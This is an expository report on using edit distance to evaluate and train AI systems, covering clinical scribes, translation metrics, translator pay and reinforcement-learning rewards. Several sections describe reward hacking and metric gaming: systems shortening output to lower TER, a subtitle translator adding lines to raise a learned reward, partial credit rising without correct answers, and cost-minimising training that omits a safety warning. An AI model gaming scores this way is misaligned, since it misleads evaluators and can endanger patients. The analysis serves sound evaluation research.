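The ear, nose and throat doctors changed about four times as much in the drafts as the family doctors did, yet they gave full marks to every draft they rated. Only three of them took part, so one person's habits could explain the difference. Even so, a manager who judged the scribe by edit rates would conclude that it did worst in the specialty where doctors reported no errors.

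Physicians found an error with a severity of 4 or 5, such as a wrong dose in the treatment plan, in 5.3% of the rated drafts. Taylor and colleagues did not report whether those drafts received more edits than others, though they say their health system is looking into how the vendor's figures relate to the ratings.

*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) also describes a group of heavy editors. It sorts clinicians by how much they changed the vocabulary of AI drafts. About 13.5% were high-intensity editors, who on average reduced everyday terms eight times as much as moderate editors did. The study suggests that they were restructuring whole drafts. To test whether a new version of its AI scribe is better, a clinic should therefore compare edits by the same doctors before and after the change, because a few heavy editors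 joining or leaving could skew the results.

### What the changes were for

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined the content of the edits that 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, made to 200 notes. They used software to find every changed word, then grouped the changes into 713 units of one or more sentences. Eight coders labelled what each unit was about, and a unit could have several labels. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the units, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Changes of terminology appeared in only 11.6% and changes of tone or certainty in 7.2%.

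The labels record the subject of each edit, not whether the draft was wrong, so they don't show that most edits repair clinical errors. One example edit changes the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to "500 mg", which corrects an obvious mistake. Another changes "cramping" to "cramping at night", which adds detail to a statement that may already have been true. Clinicians also replaced the brand name Lexapro with its generic name, escitalopram. Guo and colleagues did not check the drafts or the final notes against recordings, so they could not separate repairs from additions.

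The same team also asked clinicians why they edit. In Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 17 of 30 clinicians mentioned correcting inaccuracies, such as a note that gave a patient the spouse's organ transplant. More mentioned other reasons, with 25 wanting details that their specialty needs, 25 editing for billing or legal reasons, and 26 wanting a note that was more professional or quicker to read. For legal protection, one had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of saying that the patient did not have it. Another recorded treatments discussed but not chosen, because the discussion justified the bill. These are counts of clinicians who mentioned each reason, not of the edits made for it.

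Whether such changes belong to the smallest fix depends on the acceptable set. Adding the missing discussion is a necessary repair if the note has to support a bill, but optional if the note only has to record the patient's condition accurately. An evaluator could also define the acceptable set as whatever the person using the draft would sign. That makes sense for a personal writing assistant, but the size of the fix for the same draft then depends on the user.

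Many edits also add facts that no system could have supplied. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied drafts and final notes from 30,000 consultations recorded by a commercial scribe. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the scribe's input did not support. For example, a doctor might add a recent laboratory result or something a colleague said in the corridor. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports that doctors added 18,140 words to 248 drafts and deleted only 2,274. Those additions may include both repairs to omissions and information that nobody said aloud.

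When doctors correct AI-drafted replies to patients, they may change far more than the smallest fix requires. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) includes a 103-word draft to a patient with a sore elbow, which suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor thought an X-ray would probably show little without an injury. Deleting the suggestion might have been enough, but the doctor kept only the first sentence of the draft and wrote a shorter reply. Doctors in that study could also ignore the draft and start with a blank page, which leaves no edits to count. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in live trials used few of these drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.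 A log of edits may therefore leave out the worst drafts.

Even edits that doctors consider important may not make a measurable difference. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), primary care doctors reviewed notes by an AI system and by other clinicians, and believed that 40% of the notes needed editing for a clinically significant reason. Independent evaluators then compared edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care. The edits may have had little effect, or the evaluators' criteria may have been too coarse to detect the effect.

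### What readers leave in the text

Under-editing is harder to study, because an error the reader leaves alone produces no entry in the log. An untouched note may be correct, or the doctor may have signed it without reading it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* makes this point about AI drafts in general, and adds that reviewers also make mistakes. In one study it describes, people and an AI system extracted quality measures from hospital records, and the people were wrong in nearly half of the cases where they and the system disagreed. Some edits in a log therefore turn correct text into errors.

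Experiments can reveal missed errors because the researchers know where the errors are. In a 2025 simulation published in *Digital Medicine* and reported by Medical Economics, primary care doctors handled AI-drafted replies to patients, and most missed critical mistakes in the drafts. In a log of their edits, each missed mistake would have looked like satisfactory text.

Readers were more careful in a smaller test. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six doctors wrote discharge notes from AI drafts. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five doctors removed the error, and the least experienced one left it in. A single error can't establish a general rate.

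Experience does not fully protect readers either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Judging a suggested category differs from checking a page of text, but both depend on the reader's willingness to disagree with the machine.

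Review still removes many errors. In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. They warn that omissions may be especially hard to catch, so a log of corrections is likely to undercount them more than other errors.

Readers may also see a problem and decide that it isn't worth fixing. The audit of the emergency drafts found six omissions. When the same six doctors wrote notes on those cases by hand, they left out the item missing from the draft in 21 of 36 notes. The researchers concluded that these details probably mattered little. An evaluator with a strict checklist would count all six omissions as errors, even though many doctors would reasonably leave the drafts as they were.

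The measured amount of under-editing can vary greatly with the standard used. *One note in three* (2026) audits 565 notes that three commercial scribes produced from 142 consultations. Two AI models tried to refute each suspected error, and the audit kept those they could not refute. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure, depending on the standard. Under the strictest standard, almost any note that a doctor signs without changes counts as under-edited.

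Taylor and colleagues recommend watching for changes in the share of notes that doctors edit heavily or not at all. A rise in untouched notes could mean that the scribe has improved or that the doctors have stopped checking, and someone has to read a sample of the notes to find out which.

### Learning what a user prefers

People who keep making the same changes would like the system to learn from those changes. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for this called PRELUDE. In each round, the system writes a text and the user edits it. The aim is to keep the total edit distance between the system's texts and the user's edited versions low over many rounds. PRELUDE assumes that a hidden preference, such as a liking for brief texts with bullet points, explains all the user's edits.

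Their method for finding that preference, CIPHER, stores descriptions in plain words and leaves the language model itself unchanged:

1. When a new task arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier tasks and the preferences it stored with them.
2. A language model combines these into one description and writes a text to match.
3. The user edits the text.
4. If the user changes very little, CIPHER stores the description it has just used. Otherwise, it asks the language model what preference would explain the edits, and stores the answer.

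The user can read the stored descriptions and correct them, which is much harder with a preference buried in a model's parameters.

To test CIPHER, Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 play the user. This simulated user had a different hidden preference for each kind of document, such as news summaries written as playful stories for young children. Over 200 summaries, it made 48,269 token edits with a system that learned nothing and 32,974 with the best version of CIPHER, a reduction of nearly a third. Over 200 emails, the total fell by 73%, from 31,103 to 8,391. With a system that was given the true preferences, the user made only 6,573 edits to the summaries and 1,851 to the emails, so CIPHER still had much room to improve, especially on summaries.

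The reduced editing means that the texts suited the user better, not that they contained fewer errors. The simulated user checked only whether a text matched the preference. It could edit an accurate summary of political news because it didn't entertain children, and accept a playful summary that contained a false claim.

Three people also edited a mixture of summaries to fit preferences the researchers gave them. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those from the system that knew the preference. This suggests that the benefit does not depend entirely on GPT-4's way of editing, though the people were not applying their own preferences.

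### Three ways to learn from an edit

CIPHER changes only the instructions that the model receives. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analyse what happens when edits are used to train the model itself. They treat edit distance as a loss, a number that training should make as small as possible:

expected cost of a draft = average edit distance from the draft to the versions users would produce

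Unlike fix size, this measure depends on what users do. If no user edits a draft, the measure is zero, even if the draft is wrong.

A stored edit can train a model in three ways:

- Imitate it. The model learns to write the user's final version when it gets the same task.
- Prefer it. The model learns that the final version is better than the draft. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by making the better text more likely relative to the worse one.
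- Minimise its cost. A second model learns to predict how much users will edit a draft, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to write drafts with a low predicted cost.

Imitating the edited texts works well if users fix everything they dislike. If they fix only half of it, the model learns to write half-fixed texts. Preference training needs only the weaker assumption that the edited version is better than the draft. Training a model to minimise the size of the edits requires predictions of edit size that stay accurate for drafts unlike those in the log.

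To prove results about these methods, Misra and colleagues have to assume something about how people edit. For any two texts A and B, they assume that

chance of editing A into B / chance of editing B into A = ideal probability of B / ideal probability of A

The ideal probabilities come from a model that best balances a low edit cost against staying close to the original model. Suppose this ideal model writes "5 mg" nine times as often as "50 mg". The equation then requires users to be nine times as likely to change "50 mg" to "5 mg" as to do the reverse. A user who corrects "50 mg" 90% of the time and wrongly changes "5 mg" 10% of the time fits this ratio, and so does a careless user with rates of 9% and 1%. The equation is a convenient simplification that fails for users who never change the right dose to the wrong one.

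They also assume that users have at least some minimum chance of turning any draft straight into the best possible answer. If that chance is 30%, one round of editing leaves the distribution of texts at most 70% as far from the ideal as before. The guarantee for imitation therefore improves as the minimum chance rises, while the guarantee for preference training does not depend on it.

The experiments used the summary and email tasks from the PRELUDE study. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts and a larger model, Qwen3 32B, played the user. A "strong" user enforced every hidden preference, while a "weak" user enforced a random selection of them each time. After training on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, each model was tested on 200 new tasks with the strong user. The table shows the average number of edits per word of the draft, so lower is better.

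| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

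Imitating the strong user's edits to summaries cut the amount of editing needed by almost half, while imitating the weak user's edits had almost no effect, which fits the theory. Preference training did well on emails, but with the strong user's edits it made summaries worse than no training did. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off the repetition before scoring, but it may still have affected the results.

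The method in the last row tries each trained model on new tasks and increasingly uses the one whose drafts need the fewest edits. Misra and colleagues recommend it because its worst result was closest to the best available (a gap of 0.159), but the combined method was almost as close (0.161). They did not run the third approach, minimising predicted cost, because it was hard to implement.

The weak user is a simple model of under-editing. It skips preferences at random, so over thousands of examples it still enforces every preference many times. Real readers may repeatedly miss the same kinds of error, and the test would not show what a model learns from their corrections.

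### When the log rewards an omission

Suppose a model drafts medicine leaflets and leaves the five-word warning "Do not take with alcohol" out of half of them. When the warning is there, pharmacists reword it to their own taste, making two edits on average whatever wording the model chooses. When it is missing, only one pharmacist in five notices and adds the five words.

| Draft | Smallest fix | Average edits in the log |
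|---|---|---|
| With the warning | 0 | 2 |
| Without the warning | 5 | 1 |

The log makes the dangerous draft look better. What a model learns from it depends on the training method.

Out of 100 drafts, 50 had the warning from the start, and pharmacists added it to another ten. A model trained to imitate the final leaflets learns from 60 with the warning and 40 without it, so it would still leave the warning out about 40% of the time.

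In preference training, a draft that nobody edited provides no signal, because the two versions are identical. The ten pairs in which someone restored the warning all favour including it, and no pair favours leaving it out. The log therefore provides a weak but correct signal about the omission.

Minimising the cost makes the omission more common. In the analysis by Misra and colleagues, the ideal probability of a draft is proportional to

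original probability × exp(−expected cost / β)

where β controls how close the trained model has to stay to the original. With β set to 1, the share of leaflets without the warning rises from 50% to 73%. If pharmacists had noticed every missing warning, its cost would have been five edits and the share would have fallen to about 5%. The warning becomes the cheaper choice only if they notice its absence more than 40% of the time.

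None of the studies described here tests this situation directly. Jeong and colleagues come closest, with an experiment on another way edits can teach a model to make errors. Real clinicians' edits are confidential, so the researchers built a substitute from the records of 5,821 hospital stays. Three small language models drafted discharge summaries, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written at the time. Nurse practitioners reviewed a sample of 25 edits and judged all of them reasonable.

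Models trained to imitate the edited summaries came closer to what clinicians write, but they also included more content that the patient's records did not support. The edited summaries contained facts missing from those records, so the models learned to add such facts with or without a source. When Jeong and colleagues reversed the unsupported edits and the edits that reflected personal style before training, the models kept much of the improvement and stayed largely faithful to the records.

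This filter can't solve the problem of the missing warning, because when a reader overlooks an error, there is no edit to keep or reverse. The experiment did not reproduce a busy reader who overlooks things, since the simulated editor had a clinician's summary to work from. The two problems could also reinforce each other if a model learns to invent plausible test results and its readers don't notice them.

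An organisation can estimate what its users miss by having careful reviewers check a random sample of drafts, including ones the users left unchanged, against the original recording or prescription. If the reviewers find 200 drafts that lacked the warning and users had restored it in 40 of them, the users' detection rate is 20%. If the log shows an average of 1 edit per draft for that error, dividing by the detection rate gives 1 / 0.2 = 5 edits, the true size of the fix. Rewording a correct warning should count as zero edits. With both adjustments, the safe leaflet again scores better than the dangerous one. This method works only for errors that users sometimes catch. If nobody ever restores the warning, the logged average is zero, and the organisation has to use the reviewers' corrections instead.

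## How an output can need a smaller fix without being better

A leaflet that is missing a warning can look better by accident, because busy pharmacists overlook the omission. Once a score decides which system a hospital buys or how much a translator earns, people also have a reason to change the score without changing the quality. A developer can build a system that writes text nobody will correct. A corrector can make fewer or more changes than the text needs, and an evaluator can count changes in a way that favors one system.

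### Saying less

Suppose a patient asks how to take and store a medicine, and the correct answer is "Take 5 mg twice daily. Store below 25 degrees." One system answers "Take 5 mg twice daily. Store below 20 degrees." Another answers "Take as directed by your doctor. Store appropriately." An editor who corrects only false statements changes one word in the first answer and none in the second, which is 11% and 0% of the correct answer's nine words. Yet the first answer gives the right dose and a slightly overcautious temperature, while the second tells the patient almost nothing.

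A required-content check prevents this. Before seeing any outputs, the evaluator lists the facts an answer must contain (here the dose, the frequency and the storage temperature), and the editor has to add any that are missing. The smallest fix then turns the vague answer into "Take 5 mg twice daily as directed by your doctor. Store below 25 degrees." That takes seven edits, or 78%. But somebody who knows the subject has to write a list for every task, and a system can still leave out anything not on it.

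The best evidence that systems learn to shorten their output comes from older translation software. *Improving the Objective Function in Minimum Error Rate Training* (He and Way, 2009) gives an example with the reference "The house is small". The translation "That is a small house" keeps the full meaning but needs three edits to match the reference, a TER of 75%. "The house" needs only two, a TER of 50%.

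He and Way then tested what happens when developers tune a system to such a score. A program searched for the settings that gave each of their systems the best score on practice texts. They tuned each system once on BLEU, which penalises short translations, and once on TER, which has no separate penalty for them. The table shows the results on new texts, with length as a percentage of the references' length.

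| Languages | Length, tuned on BLEU | Length, tuned on TER | Edits per 100 words, tuned on BLEU | Edits per 100 words, tuned on TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 99% | 89% | 62.0 | 59.2 |
| French to English | 100% | 93% | 52.5 | 52.6 |
| Chinese to English | 102% | 77% | 69.6 | 63.5 |

Tuning on TER made the translations shorter every time. In Chinese-to-English translation, the tuned output needed about six fewer edits per 100 words but was 23% shorter than the references. Having several references for each translation did not prevent the shortening.

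Short translations aren't always bad, so the table alone doesn't show that quality suffered. In *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* (2010), Cer, Manning and Jurafsky asked online workers to compare translations from systems tuned on different metrics. For 57.5% of 200 Chinese sentences, the workers preferred the system tuned on BLEU to the one tuned on TERp, a version of TER that accepts synonyms. For Arabic, they had no clear preference.

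Earlier studies had found that TER and TERp predicted people's ratings better than BLEU did. A metric can therefore rank existing translations well and still be a poor target, because tuning favors translations that the metric overrates. Cer and colleagues did not test whether missing words caused the workers' preference.

Another defence is to tune on two metrics with opposite weaknesses. When He and Way added BLEU and TER together, the length of the Chinese-to-English translations rose from 77% to 90%. They also tried tuning on BLEU while rejecting any settings that made TER worse. In French to English, this produced translations that were a normal length and needed fewer edits than those tuned on TER alone. In Chinese to English, the translations were 6% too long and needed more edits than those tuned on BLEU alone, so a combination that works for one language pair may not work for another.

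### Padding and safe wording

If an evaluator divides the number of edits by the length of the output, a 20-word answer that needs two edits has an edit rate of 10%. Adding 20 correct but useless words lowers the rate to 5%. The evaluator can prevent this drop by dividing by a fixed length, such as that of a reference answer written in advance. An open-ended question has no natural length to divide by, so the evaluator can report edits per answer instead of per word.

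Length also affects learned metrics, which are trained on people's judgements of quality. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested six metrics that score translations without a reference, some learned and some based on prompting a language model. They started with a passage of one or two correctly translated sentences and added four more correctly translated passages from the same document. All six metrics gave the longer text a lower score in all ten language pairs. On a scale from 0 to 100, the learned metric MetricX-24 lowered the score by between 4 and 8 points, as much as it should for one or two minor errors.

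Zhang and colleagues also compared 1,759 pairs of translations that two bilingual annotators had judged equally good. Both translations in a pair were of the same text, but one was shorter. For translations into English, the learned metric CometKiwi rated the shorter version higher 60.4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to find errors, rated it higher only 42.2% of the time. A developer who knows which metric the evaluator uses could therefore raise a system's score a little by making its translations shorter or longer.

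The researchers traced MetricX-24's bias to its training data, which contained few long, error-free translations. Adjusting the training for length largely removed the bias, but only someone who can retrain the metric can do that.

A system can also learn to add content. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a subtitle translator to raise its score from a learned model of quality, which did not count edits. The score kept rising, but the translator began adding lines that were not in the original, and its translations ended up worse than those of a model that had only imitated good examples. The length of the translations stayed roughly normal, so checking length alone would not have exposed the problem.

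A system can also lower its edit rate by copying safe wording, though this is harder to document. Suppose 80 out of 100 chest X-rays are normal, and a system gives all 100 patients the same 40-word report saying that nothing is wrong, without examining any images. The 80 normal reports need no edits. If each of the other 20 needs ten, the total is 200 edits in 4,000 words, or 5%. A second system examines every image but makes mistakes that need three edits per 40-word report. Its rate is 7.5%, so it scores worse than the first.

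Scoring the abnormal X-rays separately reveals the difference, because the copied report's rate is then 25%, while the other system's is still 7.5%. To do this, the evaluator needs radiologists to label the images first and enough abnormal images for a fair comparison. These figures are invented, and none of the studies described here caught a system using a copied report this way.

Developers who have seen the references can train a system to repeat them, which gives a fix size of zero on the test however the system performs on other inputs. Keeping the references hidden prevents this. But developers then can't see why their system lost points or dispute a bad reference, and once the evaluator publishes the references, it has to write new ones.

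### Correctors who leave errors in

If correctors accept doubtful text, a system gets a better score even when its developer is honest. In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016) had professional translators correct English-to-Spanish output from several systems. The system with the lowest BLEU score needed the most editing, but its corrected translations were still the worst. The translators had left more problems in its output, so the number of edits understated how far behind it was.

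The International Federation of Translators warns in its position paper on post-editing (FIT, 2021) that people who constantly correct bad machine translations may come to accept poor language and correct too little, but it doesn't say how often this happens. Correctors can also choose whichever changes the program counts as the fewest edits, as the coached editors in the early TER studies did.

The evaluator can have a second person correct a sample of the same outputs without knowing which system wrote them or what the first corrector changed. Hiding the system matters because someone who works for its developer may be more forgiving. If the first corrector makes far fewer edits than the second for only one of the systems, something is probably wrong. Careful editors also differ, so a gap on a single text proves little. At the GALE editors' speed of seven words a minute, a second pass over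 1,000 words takes about two and a half hours.

An expert also has to audit a random sample of the outputs that nobody edited. If 100 unedited outputs contain no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 outputs without a serious error, and the expert will spend most of the time reading text that is fine.

In *Edit distance: not a miracle cure* (2022), Schelfhout, who works for RWS, a company that sells translation services, recommends investigating unusually high or low edit rates. Checking these cases is cheaper than a random audit, but correctors who know about the check could make a few pointless edits to avoid attention, so the audit should also include some lightly edited outputs.

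### Paying translators by the edit

Correctors have the clearest reason to change their editing when their pay depends on how much they edit. Some agencies pay translators by edit distance for correcting machine translations. Software compares the machine's text with the translator's final version, and the share of the text that changed determines the pay per word. The blog post *wanted fair and simple compensation* (2011) argues that this method is simple, transparent and easy to calculate for each segment. A segment approved unchanged earns very little, and one that needs complete rewriting earns the full translation rate.

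Girletti and Lefer (2024), in *Introducing MTPE Pricing in Translator Training*, tried such a scheme with translation students in Belgium. The students used these rates, based on a normal translation rate of €0.10 a word.

| Share of the machine's text changed | Pay per word |
|---|---|
| 0% | €0.01 |
| 1–25% | €0.04 |
| 26–74% | €0.08 |
| 75–100% | €0.10 |

One of the texts had 196 words. Changing 49 of them (25%) earns €7.84, while changing 51 (26%) earns €15.68, so a translator just below the boundary could double the pay with two unnecessary edits. Two of the 20 students ended up above the boundary, but they had finished editing before they saw the rates, so they can't have done it for the money. A smooth scale would remove the jump, but each unnecessary edit would still earn a little extra.

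The scheme also pays badly for careful checking. A translator who reads all 196 words and finds nothing to correct earns €1.96. Schelfhout's example is a sentence about a cell-growing device, full of technical terms that the translator has to look up even if the machine translated them all correctly. A translator who skips looking them up earns the same amount in less time.

Buyers have the opposite incentive, because fewer edits mean a smaller bill. A buyer can ask for light editing, or use software that doesn't record all of the work. Girletti and Lefer found that their editing tool recorded no change when a translator edited a segment but forgot to confirm it. They describe this as a technical problem and do not accuse buyers of exploiting it.

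Sakamoto and Bawa Mason (2024), in *In search of a fair MTPE pricing model*, interviewed managers from eight translation companies as a group. Four of the companies used edit distance in some way. Three of those used it only with some clients and paid their translators differently, and two risked losing money as a result. Another company couldn't calculate the price itself, so its translators weren't paid until the client had worked out the bill. One manager said that good translators refuse to work this way.

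Another manager worried that dishonest translators would over-edit to get the numbers they wanted. GALA's *Guidelines for Dealing with Compensation Models*, from an association of translation companies, call this a conflict of interest, since post-editors are supposed to leave good text alone. The Belgian students raised the same concern. These are all warnings about what could happen, and none of these sources compared the edits of translators paid by edit distance with those of translators paid another way.

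Such a comparison would be needed to prove the point, because translators over-edit for other reasons too. For *The use of machine translation in human translation workflows*, Nunes Vieira and Alonso (2018) interviewed 30 translators, managers and technology specialists in 11 countries. One company representative said that every newcomer to post-editing they had met tried to change everything. Rico Pérez (2024), in *Re-thinking Machine Translation Post-Editing Guidelines*, says translators find it hard to tell essential changes from matters of preference. A buyer therefore can't tell from a high edit count whether the translator was padding the bill, being careful or dealing with a bad draft.

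Nunes Vieira and Alonso, who worked with Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting, recommend against using edit distance as the only basis for pay. FIT says in its position paper that full post-editing requires professional skills and that the pay should reflect this, but it doesn't discuss edit distance. Before the students worked out what they would earn, seven out of 20 thought that pay by edit distance was the fairest of three methods. Afterwards, none of the 15 who answered wanted to use it.

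The other methods also have problems. Translated's *fair rate policy* bases pay on the time professional translators need per word, including time spent reading and thinking. But GALA points out that people disagree about whether to count pauses and research, and that tracking time can be intrusive. A translator paid by the hour can also earn more by working slowly. A fixed rate per word doesn't reward extra edits, but it does reward hurrying and leaving errors in.

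An organisation that wants to use edit counts to judge a system should therefore not pay correctors by those counts. It can pay them by the hour and audit a sample of their work, although it won't know the exact cost in advance.

### The evaluator's choices

An evaluator can change which system has the lower error rate by counting characters instead of words. Suppose two systems each write 100 words, with an average of five letters per word. The first gets one letter wrong in each of ten words, and the second gets every letter wrong in five words. The first system's error rate is 10% counted in words and 2% counted in characters, ignoring spaces. The second system's is 5% either way.

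The choice of reference can have the same effect, because comparison with a single fixed reference penalises a correct paraphrase that an editor would leave alone. The standard formulas also divide by different lengths. Sakamoto and Bawa Mason describe agencies that divide by the number of words in the machine's output, whereas Slator, a translation industry news and research company, describes dividing by the length of the longer version.

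Differences like these can change published results a great deal. Cer and colleagues scored the same Chinese-to-English translations at 66.8 for WER and 76.8 for TER. TER was higher, even though it allows every edit that WER does and also allows moves, because their program divided WER by the length of the closest reference and TER by the average length of all the references. For one set of Arabic translations, TER was 45.3 and TERp was 59.8. Cer and colleagues attribute this gap to differences in how the programs prepare the text, such as whether they remove punctuation.

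These examples show that an evaluator could flatter a system, but they don't show anyone doing it on purpose. Evaluators can guard against this by announcing the unit, the reference, the denominator and the exact counting program before the test. They then can't fix a bad choice partway through without raising suspicion, but if the plan proves flawed, they can publish results from both the original and the corrected method.

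When the references are hidden, nobody but the evaluator can tell whether they favour one system. The evaluator can give a copy of the references to an independent organisation before the test and publish them afterwards. Other people can then check the results, but the evaluator needs new references for the next test.

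## Rewarding a model for small fixes

Developers can use edit distance to train a model as well as to evaluate one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a task, a program gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Edit distance can enter the reward in two ways:

- Partial credit: a wrong answer earns more the closer it is to a correct one.
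- An edit penalty: a repair earns less the more it changes the text or program that the model received.

Suppose a model has to repair a leaflet that says "50 mg" instead of "5 mg". If it returns the leaflet unchanged, it gets no edit penalty, and it still gets almost full partial credit because the leaflet is one character away from correct. Neither the penalty nor the credit measures whether the patient gets the right dose.

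### Partial credit for coming close

To teach models an exact film quotation, Clay and colleagues used this reward:

reward = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

The researchers measured the size of the fix and the length of the quotation in characters. The quotation has 68 characters, so a model that writes only "life is like a box of chocolates" is 36 characters short and earns 1 − 36/68 = 0.47. With an all-or-nothing reward, it would earn 0. The table shows how often four models produced the whole quotation before and after training.

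| Model | Before training | All-or-nothing reward | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Partial credit made the most difference for models that produced the quotation on rare occasions. Qwen2-7B didn't need it, and Qwen3-8B gained nothing from it, even though the distance reward gives some credit to almost any English sentence. Unrelated sentences share letters with the quotation mostly by chance, so small differences in reward probably did little to guide Qwen3-8B toward it.

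The distance reward also has a weakness near the end of training. Clay and colleagues first taught Qwen3-1.7B the quotation from examples. The all-or-nothing reward then raised its success rate from 14.0% to 98.7%, and the distance reward did worse. They suggest that the distance reward gives too little incentive to get the text exactly right. Writing "was" for "is" already earns 0.97, so correcting it adds only 0.03.

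Counting the characters that need changing makes little sense for a maths problem. If the correct answer is 117, 118 and 417 are equally close to it, although 118 may come from a nearly complete solution. Clay and colleagues therefore had a second model check for five steps in the solution to one competition problem. The steps earned a reward of up to 0.6 in total, with more for the later ones, and the correct answer earned 1. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on that problem rose from 4% to 92%, compared with 10% when only the answer was rewarded.

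The same experiment shows how partial credit can mislead a developer. Clay and colleagues had trained one version of the model to avoid the solution. When this version received credit for steps, its average reward climbed to about 0.6 even though it never gave the correct answer, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen steady progress.

### Rewarding similarity to a human patch

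Most software bugs have more than one correct fix, but developers leave a record of the fix they chose. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, collected bug reports from the code-sharing site GitHub, together with the patches that developers had accepted. A model read each report and the relevant files, then wrote its own patch. A patch in the wrong format earned −1. Any other patch earned its similarity to the human one, which a standard Python function calculates as

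similarity = 2 × characters in matching stretches / total characters in both patches

This reward doesn't require running the software. Running it takes a lot of work because each project needs its own working setup before its tests can start. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which uses a similar reward, this difficulty had limited earlier training sets to around 10,000 examples.

Wei and colleagues tested their trained model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which tests decide whether a patch works. They gave each model the files that needed changing and allowed one patch per issue. The model trained on similarity fixed 34.8% of the issues, compared with 29.6% for a version trained on example solutions. The original Llama model fixed 5.4%, largely because only 12% of its patches had the right format. With 500 attempts per issue and tests to help choose among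 them, the model trained on similarity reached 41.0%.

Rewarding similarity therefore improved the repairs themselves, not just their resemblance to human ones. Wei and colleagues did not train a model on test results, so the study can't show whether rewarding similarity worked as well as running the tests would have. When they rewarded only patches identical to the human one, the model almost never wrote such a patch, the average reward stayed near zero, and the repairs were worse.

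Ranking patches by similarity can still put them in the wrong order. Suppose a website should admit people aged 18 or over, but the code says `if age > 18:`. The developer changes this to `if age >= 18:`. The table gives the similarity between the developer's new line and two lines a model might write instead.

| Model's line | Who gets in | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `if age <= 18:` | Children, and nobody over 18 | 0.92 |
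| `if not age < 18:` | Everyone aged 18 or over | 0.76 |

The wrong line gets the higher score because it differs from the developer's line by one character. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep a model from exploring correct solutions that look different from the developer's.

Later rewards deal with part of this problem. *Nemotron-Cascade* gives a reward of 0 to a model that returns the original code unchanged, because that code is already very similar to the corrected code. It compares most other patches by meaning instead of wording. For security flaws, *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) combines shared wording with similarity in the program's syntax tree and in how control and data flow through it. Its syntax score is the share of the human patch's subtrees that also occur in the model's patch, so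 adding unnecessary code doesn't lower that part of the reward. Both methods still compare the model's patch with a single human one.

### When a mistaken reward does harm

A reward can be wrong about some answers without doing much damage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out when it matters. A model gives every possible answer an internal score, and answers with higher scores are more likely. In the simplest case they analyse, an answer's score grows at the rate

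probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

An answer with an above-average reward gains, but if the model rarely writes it, it gains slowly.

Suppose a model writes the correct answer 0.1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, and these answers earn rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the values Shang and colleagues used in a simulation. The average reward is then −0.64. The correct answer's score grows at 0.001 × 1.64 = 0.0016, while the mediocre answer's grows at 0.2 × 1.44 = 0.29, about 175 times as fast. Before long the model writes the mediocre answer almost every time and has few correct answers to learn from. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay in learning the correct answer can be arbitrarily long if that answer starts out rare enough. Giving the mediocre answer the lowest reward understates its quality, but it gets the model to the correct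 answer sooner.

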